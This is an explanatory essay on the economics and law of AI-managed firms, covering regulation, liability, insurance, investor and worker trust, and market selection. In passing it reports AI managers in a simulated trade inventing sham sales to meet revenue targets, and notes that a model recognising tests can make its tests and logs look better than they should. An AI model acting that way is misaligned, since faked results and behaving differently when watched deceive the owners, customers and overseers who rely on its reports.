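Businesses with more sales can also learn faster. Suppose a café sells ten items a day and its manager tries a change that raises this to twelve. Daily sales vary so much that the manager would need about 22 days of data from before the change and 22 from after it to tell the improvement from chance. A website with 10,000 sales a day could detect the same 20 per cent improvement with about half an hour of data from before and after. Even an AI manager that is good at learning from results would therefore have very little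 data to learn from in such a small café.

Automated trading has produced large profits under human control. Virtu Financial, an American firm whose software buys and sells shares within fractions of a second, disclosed in 2014 that it had lost money on only one of 1,238 trading days. People designed its strategies and set its limits, while the software decided on the individual trades, which no human could have approved one at a time.

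Such speed also gives people little time to correct a mistake. In August 2012 faulty software at another American trading firm, Knight Capital, sent millions of unintended orders into the stock market. Knight lost more than $440 million in the about 45 minutes its staff took to stop the software.

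## How far do legal requirements favour human-controlled firms?

Knight Capital paid a $12 million fine in 2013 for breaking an American rule on access to stock markets. The rule requires brokers to have automatic checks that block mistaken orders, and the chief executive must certify those checks once a year, but nobody has to approve each order. Many other laws that call for a human also don't require one to approve each decision, so they put AI-managed firms at less of a disadvantage than one might expect.

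A law favours human-controlled firms only if complying with it costs AI-managed firms more. A hygiene inspection costs a café the same whether a person or an AI manages it. If a law requires a human, an AI-managed firm may have to pay for one once, every year or for every decision. Sometimes it need only appoint a nominee, who holds the post on paper and decides nothing.

In the invented example of three firms making the same product, AI management saved 20 cents a unit compared with human control. A nominee who charges $10,000 a year would use up the whole saving at 50,000 units a year, but only 5 per cent of it at a million units. A human check that costs 20 cents a unit would use up the whole saving however many units the firm made.

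### A human name on the board

In 2022, 68 per cent of America's 500 largest companies were incorporated in Delaware, according to *Delaware Takes Steps Towards The "AI Corporation"* (2026), a review of the state's plans for AI by the law firm Fasken. Every director of a Delaware corporation must be a human being, and Britain requires each company to have at least one human director. Neither rule stops directors from approving whatever an AI recommends.

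Limited liability companies, a simpler form popular with small businesses, need no directors. Their owners write an operating agreement that sets out how the company will be run. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) explains that in 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern showed that such an agreement could put software in control. The company is a legal person even though the software is not, so the software can use the company's rights to own property, sign contracts and hire lawyers.

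Directors of a Delaware corporation also have a duty to oversee it. Under a line of cases that began with *Caremark* in 1996, they are liable if, in bad faith, they fail to set up a system for learning about serious legal risks or ignore what it reports. In 2019 the state's supreme court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The shareholder alleged that the board had no committee or regular procedure for discussing food safety.

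A nominee who never looks at anything therefore takes a risk. But a director who reads monthly safety reports and follows up on the bad ones would probably comply, and an AI-managed firm can have such a director without asking them to approve prices or contracts. At two days a month and $1,000 a day, the director would cost $24,000 a year.

Opening a bank account also requires a person. American banks generally have to identify everyone who owns at least 25 per cent of a corporate customer, and one individual with significant responsibility for running it. The owner of an AI-managed firm can usually be both, and most of the burden comes when the firm opens the account. A company that no human owned or ran could not answer the bank's questions honestly. Mona, the AI that manages the Stockholm café, had a similar problem when it couldn't use BankID.

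### Decisions that need a person

European law goes further for decisions that seriously affect individuals. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. A firm may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract or the person explicitly consents, but it must then offer human intervention on request. National or EU law can also authorise automation, with its own safeguards. Under official guidance, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, so a nominee who only approves the system's decisions doesn't count.

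If a lender receives 50,000 applications a year, 2 per cent of applicants ask for a human, and each request takes half an hour, the work comes to 500 hours a year, which is only about a quarter of one full-time job.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, covers companies that organise work such as deliveries and taxi rides through an app. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend a worker's account or end their contract, but software may still assign jobs. A platform with 10,000 couriers might suspend or dismiss 300 of them a month. At 20 minutes each, those decisions would take 100 hours, while the platform's software could assign a million deliveries in the same month without human approval.

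The EU AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" uses, which include hiring, dismissal and credit scoring. Firms that use AI for these purposes must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest. These rules don't cover the ordinary buying and pricing that take up most of a shop manager's day. Mona can change the price of a sandwich without a human, but dismissing a barista without human involvement would probably breach Article 22 of the GDPR.

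Professional licences also require people. A Delaware law in force since April 2026 prevents non-human entities from holding licences as doctors or nurses, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. AI-managed and human-controlled clinics therefore both have to employ human doctors. The law favours human-controlled firms only when it reserves the management for people as well as the work. In most American states, for example, a non-lawyer can't be a director of a law firm or direct its lawyers' professional judgement, so an AI could manage the firm's billing but not its cases.

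The European duties likewise apply to any firm that automates these decisions. A human-controlled delivery platform that uses the same software needs the same 100 hours of human work. Human control saves money here mainly in small firms, where the owner would have made the decisions anyway. A café owner with two baristas, for example, doesn't need to hire a reviewer to decide whether to dismiss one.

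### Work that somebody has to answer for

A firm may need a responsible party even where no law requires a human. In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) argue that AI makes it easier to outsource a task, but not always easier to hand over responsibility for the result. In their theory, this depends on how expensive the result is to check and whether anyone else can take responsibility for it.

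Reading figures off an invoice is easy to check, so a company can buy that service from almost any AI supplier. An audit is hard to check, and the auditor who signs it can't pass the responsibility on. A firm can buy legal drafting but needs an accountable lawyer for what it files in court. Suppose preparing an audit costs $10,000 and the review before signing costs $20,000. If AI cuts the cost of preparation by 90 per cent, the total falls by only 30 per cent, from $30,000 to $21,000.

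Hydari and Muzaffar also describe a problem they call rule debt. A company might tell an AI agent in a prompt when to escalate a complaint or how to rank suppliers. Hundreds of these instructions can pile up without an owner, a date or a test, and somebody eventually has to find them and reconcile them with official policy. This happened on a small scale at Andon Market, where Luna wrote a staff handbook and then forgot about it.

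The theory explains where responsibility is likely to stay, but it doesn't imply that a human must run the firm. The responsible party can be an organisation, so an AI-managed manufacturer could hire an audit firm just as its rivals do. The manufacturer could also keep a dated list of its own rules, probably more easily than human managers could. Hydari and Muzaffar illustrate their argument with cases such as procurement and clinical decisions, but they do not measure how much any of these costs matter.

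### Who pays for the harm?

If an AI manager injures a customer or breaks a contract, the victim would normally claim from the company. The victim may also be able to claim from the AI's developer or from a person whose carelessness contributed. For products sold from 9 December 2026, new EU rules treat software as a product, so people injured by a defective AI can claim from its maker without proving that the maker was careless.

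A company that causes harm can pay only what it has, and its owners normally don't have to make up the rest. Suppose a firm with $100,000 has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $10 million of harm. The expected harm is $100,000 a year, but the firm can expect to pay only $1,000 of it. A safety measure that costs $20,000 and halves the risk would prevent $50,000 of expected harm but save the firm only $500. A firm that skips the measure can charge lower prices than a more careful rival.

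Human-controlled companies can take advantage of this too, but their directors may lose their jobs or reputations, or go to prison, which gives them a reason to spend the $20,000. Fasken reports that critics of AI-run companies see the loss of these deterrents as a serious weakness. An AI-managed firm's owner would still fear prosecution for deliberate crimes, but might know much less about what the company was doing.

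Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft from June, would create the "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, which has one owner and an AI agent as its manager. The owner would not have to pay for harm the AIC caused, as long as the AIC was adequately capitalised at the time, meaning that it had enough capital for its business and could pay its debts when they fell due. Its assets would also have to exceed its liabilities by a minimum amount set by the Secretary of State, and it would have to hold at least that amount in cash or similar assets.

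If the minimum were $250,000, an AIC with little more than that could cause $10 million of harm and leave about $9.75 million unpaid. The owner would be protected from paying the rest, except after using the company for fraud or a wilful violation of the law, or after letting it do business that the owner should have known was outside its stated purpose. But another clause requires the owner to keep adding money so that the AIC stays adequately capitalised, and creditors could enforce it. Read literally, this clause might make the owner pay for the $10 million, and a court would have to decide which clause prevails.

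The AIC would cost more than an ordinary limited liability company, for which Delaware requires no minimum capital. If $250,000 earns 4 per cent in the bank but could earn 10 per cent elsewhere, holding it in cash costs $15,000 a year. An owner who wanted to avoid liability cheaply might do better to form an ordinary company and follow the AI's advice.

ACAMS Today, a publication about financial crime, warns that AI agents could create hundreds of companies, each with its own limited liability. Delaware's draft would prevent one AIC from owning another, but ordinary companies can already own one another in long chains.

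### What insurers will cover

Insurance can pay victims more than a small company owns, and it gives the company a reason to be careful if safer firms pay lower premiums. But insurers have begun to exclude AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude claims arising from generative AI. For directors' and professional liability policies, the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion that applies to any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI. Some specialist insurers, however, sell separate cover for losses caused by AI errors.

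An insurance exclusion based on the use of AI affects a human-controlled firm that uses the same AI as much as it affects an AI-managed one. The two would pay different premiums only if an insurer believed that a human prevented claims. If a firm has a 1 per cent chance each year of a $5 million claim, and the insurer adds 30 per cent to the expected cost, the annual premium is $65,000. A person who could halve the risk would save the firm $32,500 a year, enough to pay for a part-time reviewer but not a full-time director.

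Exclusions could also make nominees more expensive. A nominee with a 1 per cent chance each year of an uninsured $1 million claim would lose an average of $10,000 a year. If the nominee previously charged $10,000 a year, the fee would have to double just to cover that loss.

### States that compete for companies

LoPucki doubts that governments can keep humans in charge of companies, and thinks competition between American states for company registrations leads to "no meaningful regulation at all". States earn money from the companies they register, and a company can choose its state and move if the rules change, so each state has a reason to offer whatever companies want. Technical.ly notes that even one permissive state could be enough to let companies avoid a requirement for human control, since other states generally accept the rules of the state where a company is registered.

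Delaware's finances are consistent with that account. Fasken reports that fees and taxes from companies bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and that Texas and Nevada are trying to attract companies away. The Secretary of State has said that income from AICs is one reason for the proposal.

She and John Nay, whose company Norm Ai leads the partnership developing the plan, also argue in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) that AI-run businesses will move offshore, beyond the reach of the courts, if America offers them no legal home. They also think a registered company gives victims a clear target to sue. But an ordinary company already does that, and critics quoted in WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* doubt that anyone needs a new kind of company.

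Under the plan, a committee of officials, lawyers and AI specialists would choose which companies to admit, and those companies could not go into banking. The AI would have to record all its actions. Each test would last at most 24 months, too short for a three-year lease like Andon Market's. Under the June draft, an AIC could test its business only with other organisations, so it could not sell coffee to passers-by. But the committee could exempt participants from licensing rules if the relevant agency agreed, which might give an AIC an advantage over a human-controlled rival that still needed a licence.

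The bill already has opponents, though the legislature will not consider it until January 2027. James Comer, chair of the US House's main investigative committee, wrote to Delaware's governor that the AIC could protect powerful AI companies from responsibility for reckless actions, according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026). Frank Burns, a Delaware legislator, expects the liability shield to encourage the use of riskier models.

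Argentina has also become more cautious. Lawyers told CNA that an automated company would need a human administrator under the original bill, but iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* cites University of Buenos Aires researchers who thought the text allowed boards made up of AI agents. According to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), even the most autonomous type of company would have needed a human legal representative, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation.

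In August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, announced that automated companies would need somebody responsible for them. But iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reports that this could be a legal person, so another company might fill the role. The academic proposal behind the bill was stricter in some ways. It included insurance, an off switch and a committee of humans who shared liability, all of which the bill leaves out, according to an expert quoted by the news agency EFE.

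Bills in the Ohio General Assembly and in Missouri would void the appointment of an AI as an officer, director or manager, according to the summary of the Missouri House of Representatives' *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*. Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*, reported in November that Ohio was unlikely to act this year. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed laws against AI personhood, but AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) points out that these laws don't settle whether an AI may run a corporation. The Ohio and Missouri bills also wouldn't stop a human director from approving everything an AI proposed.

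So far, the governments that want AI-run companies have proposed stricter rules for them than LoPucki's race would suggest. His argument is stronger for ordinary companies, which AI can already run through a willing owner or nominee. Davis (2026), in *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees*, replies that governments could require companies to disclose their owners and directors, and so exclude non-human ones. The US Congress passed a law in 2021 that required most small companies to report their owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. Even full disclosure would not show whether the listed owners and directors made the decisions themselves.

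LoPucki also expects AI-run entities to have their greatest comparative advantage in crime, because they have no bodies to arrest and no fear of punishment. That makes them dangerous but would not help them much in ordinary markets, where a lawful business needs banks, suppliers and courts to enforce its contracts. The police can also seize a business's servers and accounts. AI Frontiers adds that an AI with its own goals would need money and computing power to pursue them, so the threat of losing these might deter it.

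In *Self-Driving Corporations?* (2020), John Armour and Horst Eidenmüller expected AI to replace human directors first in "self-driving subsidiaries", companies with a narrow job inside a larger group. Delaware's AIC, with its single owner, would suit this arrangement. Armour and Eidenmüller argued that company law would then have to shift its focus from protecting shareholders against managers to protecting outsiders against "algorithmic failure", meaning unlawful and harmful acts by the software. That would make the goals companies give their AI a matter of public concern.

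Regulating goals would be difficult, though. In the simulated coffee trade, an ordinary revenue target led some AI managers to invent sales. Liability rules and compulsory insurance could protect outsiders without anyone having to judge a firm's goals, and could apply equally to human-controlled firms that use the same AI.

### Where a nominee is enough

| Requirement | When it costs money | Would a nominee satisfy it? |
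|---|---|---|
| Human directors | Every year | Yes |
| Directors' duty to oversee | A few days a month | No, but the director need not approve each decision |
| Bank identity checks | Mostly when opening an account | Not honestly, but a real owner can |
| Human review of automated decisions (Article 22) | When somebody asks for it | No |
| Human decisions on suspending platform workers | On every such decision | No |
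| Professional licences | On all licensed work | No, but both kinds of firm pay |
| Minimum capital for a Delaware AIC (proposed) | For as long as the company exists | No, it takes the owner's money |

An AI-managed wholesaler that sells to other companies and has few staff could probably comply with most of these rules for about $24,000 a year, the cost of the part-time director. Its human-controlled rival would have little legal advantage unless both were very small. An AI-managed recruiter or lender in Europe would have to give people real authority over many individual cases, though not over its prices or investments.

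A legislature that wanted humans in real control of every company would have to examine how directors behave, not just their job titles. It could check, for instance, how often they had read a proposal and rejected it. Some human boards approve whatever their chief executive suggests, and they would fail that test too.

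## Would investors, customers and workers trust an AI-managed firm?

Even where AI-managed firms are legal, they need people who are willing to lend to them, buy from them and work for them. Investors, customers and workers all commit money or time before they know how a firm will treat them. If they trust AI managers less than human ones, AI-managed firms will have to offer better terms, which could use up what they save by removing human decisions.

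### How much investors will put in

*Financial Intermediation, Loanable Funds, and the Real Sector* (Holmström and Tirole, 1997) explains why a firm can fail to raise money for a good project. Suppose a project costs 100 and pays either 150 or nothing. If its manager runs it faithfully, it succeeds with probability 0.9 and returns 135 on average. If the manager misbehaves, the probability falls to 0.5, but the manager gains a private benefit *B*, such as an easier life or contracts for friends.

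Investors can't see how the manager behaves, so they have to make faithfulness worthwhile. If the manager receives *w* when the project succeeds and nothing when it fails, a faithful manager can expect 0.9*w* and an unfaithful one 0.5*w* + *B*. The manager stays faithful only if *w* is at least *B*/0.4. Investors can share what is left, and its expected value is the firm's pledgeable income, the most it can credibly promise them:

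0.9 × (150 − *B*/0.4)

If *B* is 8, the manager must receive 20, and investors can expect up to 117. Ignoring interest, they will fund the project's whole cost of 100. If *B* is 24, the manager must receive 60 and investors can expect only 81, so the firm has to put in the other 19. A firm that doesn't have 19 can't go ahead, even though the project would return 135.

Monitoring can replace some of the firm's own money. For example, a bank might spend 4 on checking the manager, which cuts *B* from 24 to 8. Nobody can see whether the bank really checks, so it must receive at least 4/0.4 = 10 if the project succeeds to have a reason to do so. Success then leaves 120 for the other investors, an expected return of 108, which is enough for the project to go ahead. Holmström and Tirole compare such a monitor to a venture capitalist, whose own stake reassures less informed investors.

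### What could replace the manager's stake?

A share of the profits disciplines a manager who wants money, but promising 60 to an AI would probably not change its behaviour. This need not hurt the firm, because an AI that wants nothing for itself has a *B* of zero, and investors could then expect the full 135.

However, investors can't be sure that an AI will be faithful. If they think it will misbehave with probability *q*, perhaps because it misreads its instructions, they can expect at most 135 − 60*q*. They would fund the whole project as long as *q* was below about 58 per cent. At 30 per cent they could expect 117, the same as with a human whose *B* is 8. An AI manager can therefore attract money even if investors don't fully trust it. This assumes, generously, that a misbehaving manager still succeeds half the time. If misbehaviour always ruined the project, investors would refuse once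 *q* passed 26 per cent.

Investors can rely partly on a human manager's self-interest. With an AI, they have to estimate *q* from tests and logs, and a model that recognises tests can make both look better than they should. They may prefer a guarantee from someone motivated by money, such as the AI's developer. A developer that promised to pay investors 20 if the project failed would lose 2 on average with a faithful AI and 10 with an unfaithful one, so it would have a reason to spend up to 8 on making the AI faithful.

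Investors also have to trust whoever can change the AI's instructions. An owner could tell an obedient AI to buy supplies from the owner's cousin at twice the market price. *B* would then be the owner's private benefit, and Holmström and Tirole's formula would apply to the owner as it did to the human manager. A firm therefore gains most from AI management when the AI replaces a hired manager who had private benefits, and very little when it replaces an owner who ran the business personally.

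### What investors have done so far

Investment funds provide something close to a market test of whether investors trust AI management. ESMA's *Artificial intelligence in EU investment funds* (2025), a study by the EU's financial markets regulator, searched 825,000 documents from 44,000 funds and found 145 funds that said they used AI or machine learning to invest. These funds held just over €13 billion, about 0.1 per cent of the assets in mainstream EU funds. AI was the main influence on decisions in only about 30 per cent of them, and those held 5 per cent of the €13 billion.

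Over the three years to early 2024, investors mostly withdrew money from AI funds, which almost always did worse than other funds at attracting it. Investors may have distrusted them, but the AI funds also gave them little reason to invest. Those that bought shares returned 1.11 per cent a quarter after costs, against 0.70 per cent for other share funds, a difference that could be due to chance. They also charged about a tenth less, either because they cost less to run or because they needed lower fees to attract investors. ESMA's figures predate today's models, and human-run companies offered all these funds.

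*The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (2025) finds that hedge funds using AI earned clearly higher risk-adjusted returns than other hedge funds in early years, but that the advantage mostly disappeared as AI investing spread. A good record from a time when few rivals had AI is therefore a poor guide to later profits. The returns of AI funds also rose and fell together more than those of other funds, so spreading money among several AI funds gives less protection.

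Older surveys found that people preferred humans to AI. Scoop's *Do Investors Trust AI For Stock Market Predictions?* reported in 2024 that 3,600 Americans who were shown forecasts for the S&P 500 share index preferred those from human analysts to those from AI. That preference may be weakening. When the pollster Opinium surveyed 836 British retail investors in 2026, 43 per cent said they would use AI when deciding where to invest. But investors can ignore bad advice from an AI, which is much harder to do when an AI manager controls the money.

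### A good name as a bond

Customers face a similar problem when they can't judge quality before they buy. Klein and Leffler (1981) argue in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* that a firm will stay honest without courts if it expects to lose more in future sales than it would gain by cheating.

Suppose a coffee roaster sells 1,000 bags a month. Good beans cost it $8 a bag and poor ones $5, and customers can't tell them apart until they brew them. At a price of $8, an honest roaster makes no profit, so it would gain $3,000 by selling poor beans for a month, even if it then lost every customer. At $8.03, a premium of 3 cents, it makes $30 a month by staying honest. At an interest rate of 1 per cent a month, that future income is worth $3,000 today, just enough to offset the gain from cheating. If customers took a year to notice, the premium would have to be about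 38 cents.

Klein and Leffler call this premium "protection money" that customers pay for quality. Competing firms spend it on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as advertising, an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit the shop. This spending works like a bond that a firm forfeits if it cheats.

The bond suits an AI manager better than a profit share does, because it can work even if the AI wants nothing for itself. An AI told to maximise the firm's long-run value should count the loss of $3,000 in future profit like any other cost. But Klein and Leffler point out that a firm with a known last day has no future sales to protect. An AI with a 30-day target is in much the same position, and some AI managers in the simulated coffee trade responded to such a target with sham sales.

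The theory also assumes that a cheat can't return to the same industry under a new name. AI could make returning easy, since an agent might be able to set up another online shop in an afternoon. If a new name costs $500 and attracts customers immediately, fear of losing the old one will deter only small frauds. Customers would then have good reason to prefer firms with something expensive to lose, such as a long lease or a famous brand.

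What does an AI itself have to lose if its owner can replace it next week? *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory*, a chapter by David Kreps first published in 1990, considers sellers who stay in business only briefly. *Kreps (1990)* (2016), an online summary, describes the model as a game in which a customer decides whether to trust a seller. Each gains 1 if the seller honours that trust, but if the seller abuses it, the seller gains 2 and the customer loses 1. A seller who plays only once will abuse trust, so no customer should offer any.

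Now suppose the seller buys a business name for a price *p* and can resell it for *p* only if nobody has abused trust under that name. Honouring trust earns the seller 1, while abusing it earns 2 − *p*. A name worth more than 1 therefore keeps even a short-lived seller honest. An owner who replaces the AI every few months still has the name to protect, so the firm has a reason to honour trust even without a lasting manager.

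An update to the AI model may still make the firm's record less informative. A shop's regular customers know how it behaved under the old model, and the new one might be more or less honest. A new human manager also changes a firm, but usually inherits colleagues who know its habits. The owner of an AI-managed firm has a reason to test each update carefully before risking the firm's reputation on it.

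If copies of one model manage a thousand shops and customers can't tell the shops apart, a fraud at one also damages the other 999. The cheating shop bears only a small part of the harm, and the model's developer bears much more. If each shop pays the developer $4,000 a month and the scandal drives away 5 per cent of them, the developer loses $200,000 a month.

*Kreps (1990)* adds the criticism that trust in the model survives only because people expect it to. If customers assume that AI-managed firms will cheat, those firms' names are worth nothing, and their owners have nothing to protect by being honest. Early scandals could make that belief self-fulfilling, and early good conduct could do the same for trust.

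### What workers say and what they do

People often object to an AI boss in principle but work normally for one. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment on MTurk, an online marketplace for small jobs, in which people with AI managers did not differ significantly from those with human managers in performance, motivation or sense of fairness. Yet in a survey from the same study, people strongly disapproved of replacing human managers with AI. The review also cites experiments in which people felt that having an algorithm as a boss lowered their status.

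Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, paid 382 people to make an iron pickaxe in the game Minecraft. Each played three ten-minute rounds. After every round, a manager rated the worker beginner, intermediate or advanced, which earned them nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents, respectively. One AI manager applied rules about how quickly workers progressed. Another had learned from online workers' ratings of gameplay videos.

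| Manager | Average pay per round | Fairness and motivation, compared with a human manager |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 29 cents | – |
| Human advised by the rule-based AI | 26 cents | No clear difference |
| Rule-based AI | 18 cents | No clear difference |
| AI trained on video ratings | 11 cents | Both lower |

Dong and colleagues warn of "silent exploitation" because the rule-based AI paid workers about 40 per cent less than human managers did without making them feel unfairly treated. Workers resented a human who rated them below their own estimate of their skill, but minded less when the rule-based AI did so. The resentment returned when a human gave the rating after seeing the AI's advice.

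For the firm, this looks like a saving in wages. But I would not expect anything like 40 per cent in a real labour market, where underpaid workers can compare pay and leave. The experiment lasted about 40 minutes, and its workers could not talk to one another. A human-controlled firm could also use the same software to set pay.

*Understanding the Nuances of How Followers Perceive AI Leadership* (Gordon, 2026) comes closer to comparing an AI manager with a human who uses AI. In the first of two experiments, 281 students read about a fictional marketing company and rated their trust in its boss on a scale from 1 to 7. A human boss scored 5.00, a human who used AI 4.66, and an AI 4.33. For two firms with the same technology, the relevant gap is the 0.33 between the AI and the human who used AI, which is half the gap between the AI and the human without it. Bosses who explained their decisions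 scored 5.03, against 4.30 for those who didn't, so explaining decisions affected trust at least as much as who was in charge.

The descriptions in that experiment presented the human as caring and the AI as focused on tasks, which may have caused some of the gap. Gordon removed these descriptions for a second experiment with 420 students, and the differences in trust were no longer statistically significant. Explanations now raised trust by about 1.9 points for both kinds of human boss but only 1.0 for the AI. An AI manager can easily explain every decision, but doing so may raise trust less than it would for a human. Students expected the AI to handle a dispute between colleagues worse than a human would, but saw no clear difference in handling a data breach.

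Reading about a boss for a few minutes can't show people what they would miss after months of working for one. In interviews for *From Tool to Agent* (2026), workers whose tasks came from AI systems said that others presumed the systems' decisions were correct, and that they had fewer chances to ask questions or negotiate exceptions. One missed the contact with managers and other workers. These are only a few people's accounts, but they suggest a practical problem: workers who can't easily question an order may carry out a bad one.

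Employees may not always know whether a person or an AI is managing them. In a field experiment, Choudhury (2024) trained an AI on a chief executive's past messages and asked employees to tell its answers from the executive's own. They recognised the AI's answers 59 per cent of the time, not much better than guessing. Employees found answers less helpful when they believed AI had written them, whether or not it had. A firm could avoid that reaction by hiding its use of AI, but employees who found out would then have a better reason to distrust the firm.

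### Would customers pay for a human?

Research on "algorithm aversion" goes back to 2015, when Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make mistakes. The best-known evidence from actual sales is an experiment that Xueming Luo and colleagues reported in 2019, with more than 6,200 customers of a Chinese financial company. A chatbot sold loans over the phone as well as skilled staff did, but telling customers at the start that they were talking to a machine cut sales by almost 80 per cent. People have since had years to get used to talking to AI, so the effect is probably smaller now.

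Those customers reacted to the seller, and customers usually have less contact with the manager. A café, for example, can have human baristas and an AI in charge of the orders. There seem to be no good measurements of how much extra people would pay for a human manager they never meet, but even a small amount could matter. In the invented example of three firms, the AI-managed one had a unit cost of $6.80 against $7.00 for its human-controlled rival, so a discount of 3 per cent would wipe out its advantage. Losing a tenth of its customers would also do so if $2.00 of the $6.80 were fixed costs, because spreading those costs over fewer sales would raise its unit cost to $7.02.

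Many buyers will never find out or care who manages a supplier. An office ordering printer paper looks at the price, the delivery date and perhaps the reviews. Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004), in *Trust among Internet Traders*, report experiments in which anonymous sellers' honesty was not enough to sustain trade, but a well-designed feedback system largely solved the problem. Customers of an AI-managed wholesaler could also rely on ratings. A human manager is more likely to be worth paying for in a nursing home or a private school, where customers find quality hard to judge and failures are hard to put right.

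### Earning trust, or growing without it

Distrust can also fade as an AI's track record grows. In the earlier example, the project succeeds with probability 0.9 under a faithful manager and 0.5 under an unfaithful one. Investors might start by giving an AI only a 10 per cent chance of being faithful, but each success would multiply the odds that it is faithful by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8.

| Successes in a row | Chance that the AI is faithful | Expected return on a project costing 100 |
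|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 81 |
| 1 | 17% | 85 |
| 2 | 26% | 91 |
| 3 | 39% | 99 |
| 4 | 54% | 107 |

After four successes, even these investors would fund the next project in full. A single failure would divide the odds by five, undoing almost three successes. A human manager might need several years to complete four projects, while four copies of an AI could run them at the same time. But the copies have the same weaknesses, so four successes in the same good year are weaker evidence than the table implies. The evidence is weaker still if the owner then changes the model, or if the AI would misbehave only when the stakes are higher.

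An owner who trusts the AI more than outsiders do can pay for those first projects, starting small and reinvesting the profits. A firm with $100,000 that earns 20 per cent a year and reinvests all of it will have $1 million in a little under 13 years. If a trusted rival earns the same return but always borrows an amount equal to its own capital, at 5 per cent interest, that capital grows by 35 per cent a year and reaches $1 million in under eight years. Distrust therefore slows a profitable firm's growth but can't stop it. An AI-managed firm that loses money, as the shops run by AI have done so far, has no profits to reinvest and needs an owner willing to cover its losses.

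An AI-managed firm can gain trust more quickly by using another company's reputation. An established company could put an AI in charge of a subsidiary and guarantee the subsidiary's debts, or an AI company could buy a business with loyal customers, as Skyfall AI plans to do. In Holmström and Tirole's model, firms with plenty of their own capital can borrow without a monitor, while those with very little can't borrow at all. Distrust is therefore a bigger obstacle to a new AI-managed manufacturer that needs a $50 million factory before its first sale than to a software firm that can start with one customer.

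## Would the more efficient firms displace the others, and how fast?

A new firm can become large only by taking business from other firms or finding customers nobody served before. Market selection is the process by which more profitable firms grow and less profitable ones shrink or close. It should favour AI-managed firms if they have lower costs. But a firm with a small advantage can take generations to displace its rivals, and they can copy the advantage in the meantime.

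### Selection without foresight

Alchian (1950) argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that selection can work even if no manager knows what they are doing. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only travellers still driving are on that road, and they appear to have chosen it wisely. Firms that happen to have low costs survive in the same way. A firm needs only a positive profit to survive, not the highest possible one, so it only has to do better than its actual rivals.

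By this reasoning, AI-managed firms could take over a market before anyone had shown that AI manages better, but only if enough owners tried it. Alchian pointed out that how common a practice becomes depends on both how often firms try it and how well it survives. A law that requires human directors, or a bank that refuses to lend to firms without them, can keep a profitable form of management rare.

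Alchian also warned against reading too much into survival, because some firms last through luck. If 1,000 AI-managed start-ups each had an even chance every year of doubling in size or closing, after ten years about one would remain, having grown to 1,024 times its original size by luck alone.

Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that economists can treat firms as if they maximised their returns, because firms that come close to doing so, whether by calculation, habit or chance, earn the money to expand. The rest survive only if someone outside keeps funding them, as Andon Labs does for Andon Market.

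Sidney Winter's *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964) objected that selection works only if firms' behaviour lasts. If a firm does well by accident and then behaves differently next year, its growth doesn't spread the behaviour that made it successful. An AI-managed firm that switches to a new model every few months has this problem, unless the new model manages in much the same way. Selection is also weak where competition is weak, since a firm without close rivals can be inefficient and still profitable.

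Winter and Richard Nelson built on this in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). The firms in their model follow routines, which are habitual ways of pricing, investing and so on. In their simulations, profitable firms expand, while unprofitable ones shrink but also search for better routines. An industry can therefore become more efficient because its inefficient firms close or because they improve.

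### From 1 per cent of the market to half

Suppose the sales of AI-managed firms grow faster than those of human-controlled rivals by a constant *g* a year. If *s* is the AI-managed share of the market, then *s*/(1 − *s*) is AI-managed sales divided by everyone else's. These are the odds of market share, and they grow exponentially from their starting value:

*s*/(1 − *s*) = *s₀*/(1 − *s₀*) × *e^(gt)*

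For a market share to grow from 1 per cent to half, the odds have to rise 99-fold, from 1:99 to 1:1, which takes 4.6/*g* years.

| Lead in growth, percentage points a year | Years from 1% to 10% | Years from 1% to 50% | Years from 1% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 | 230 | 340 |
| 10 | 24 | 46 | 68 |
| 25 | 10 | 18 | 27 |
| 50 | 5 | 9 | 14 |

*A simple substitution model of technological change* (Fisher and Pry, 1971) found that a curve of this kind fits many cases of a new technology replacing an old one. American factories, for example, got about 5 per cent of their mechanical power from electric motors in 1899 and about half in 1919, which corresponds to a lead of roughly 15 points a year. But existing factories bought electric motors too, so the curve doesn't show that new firms drove out old ones.

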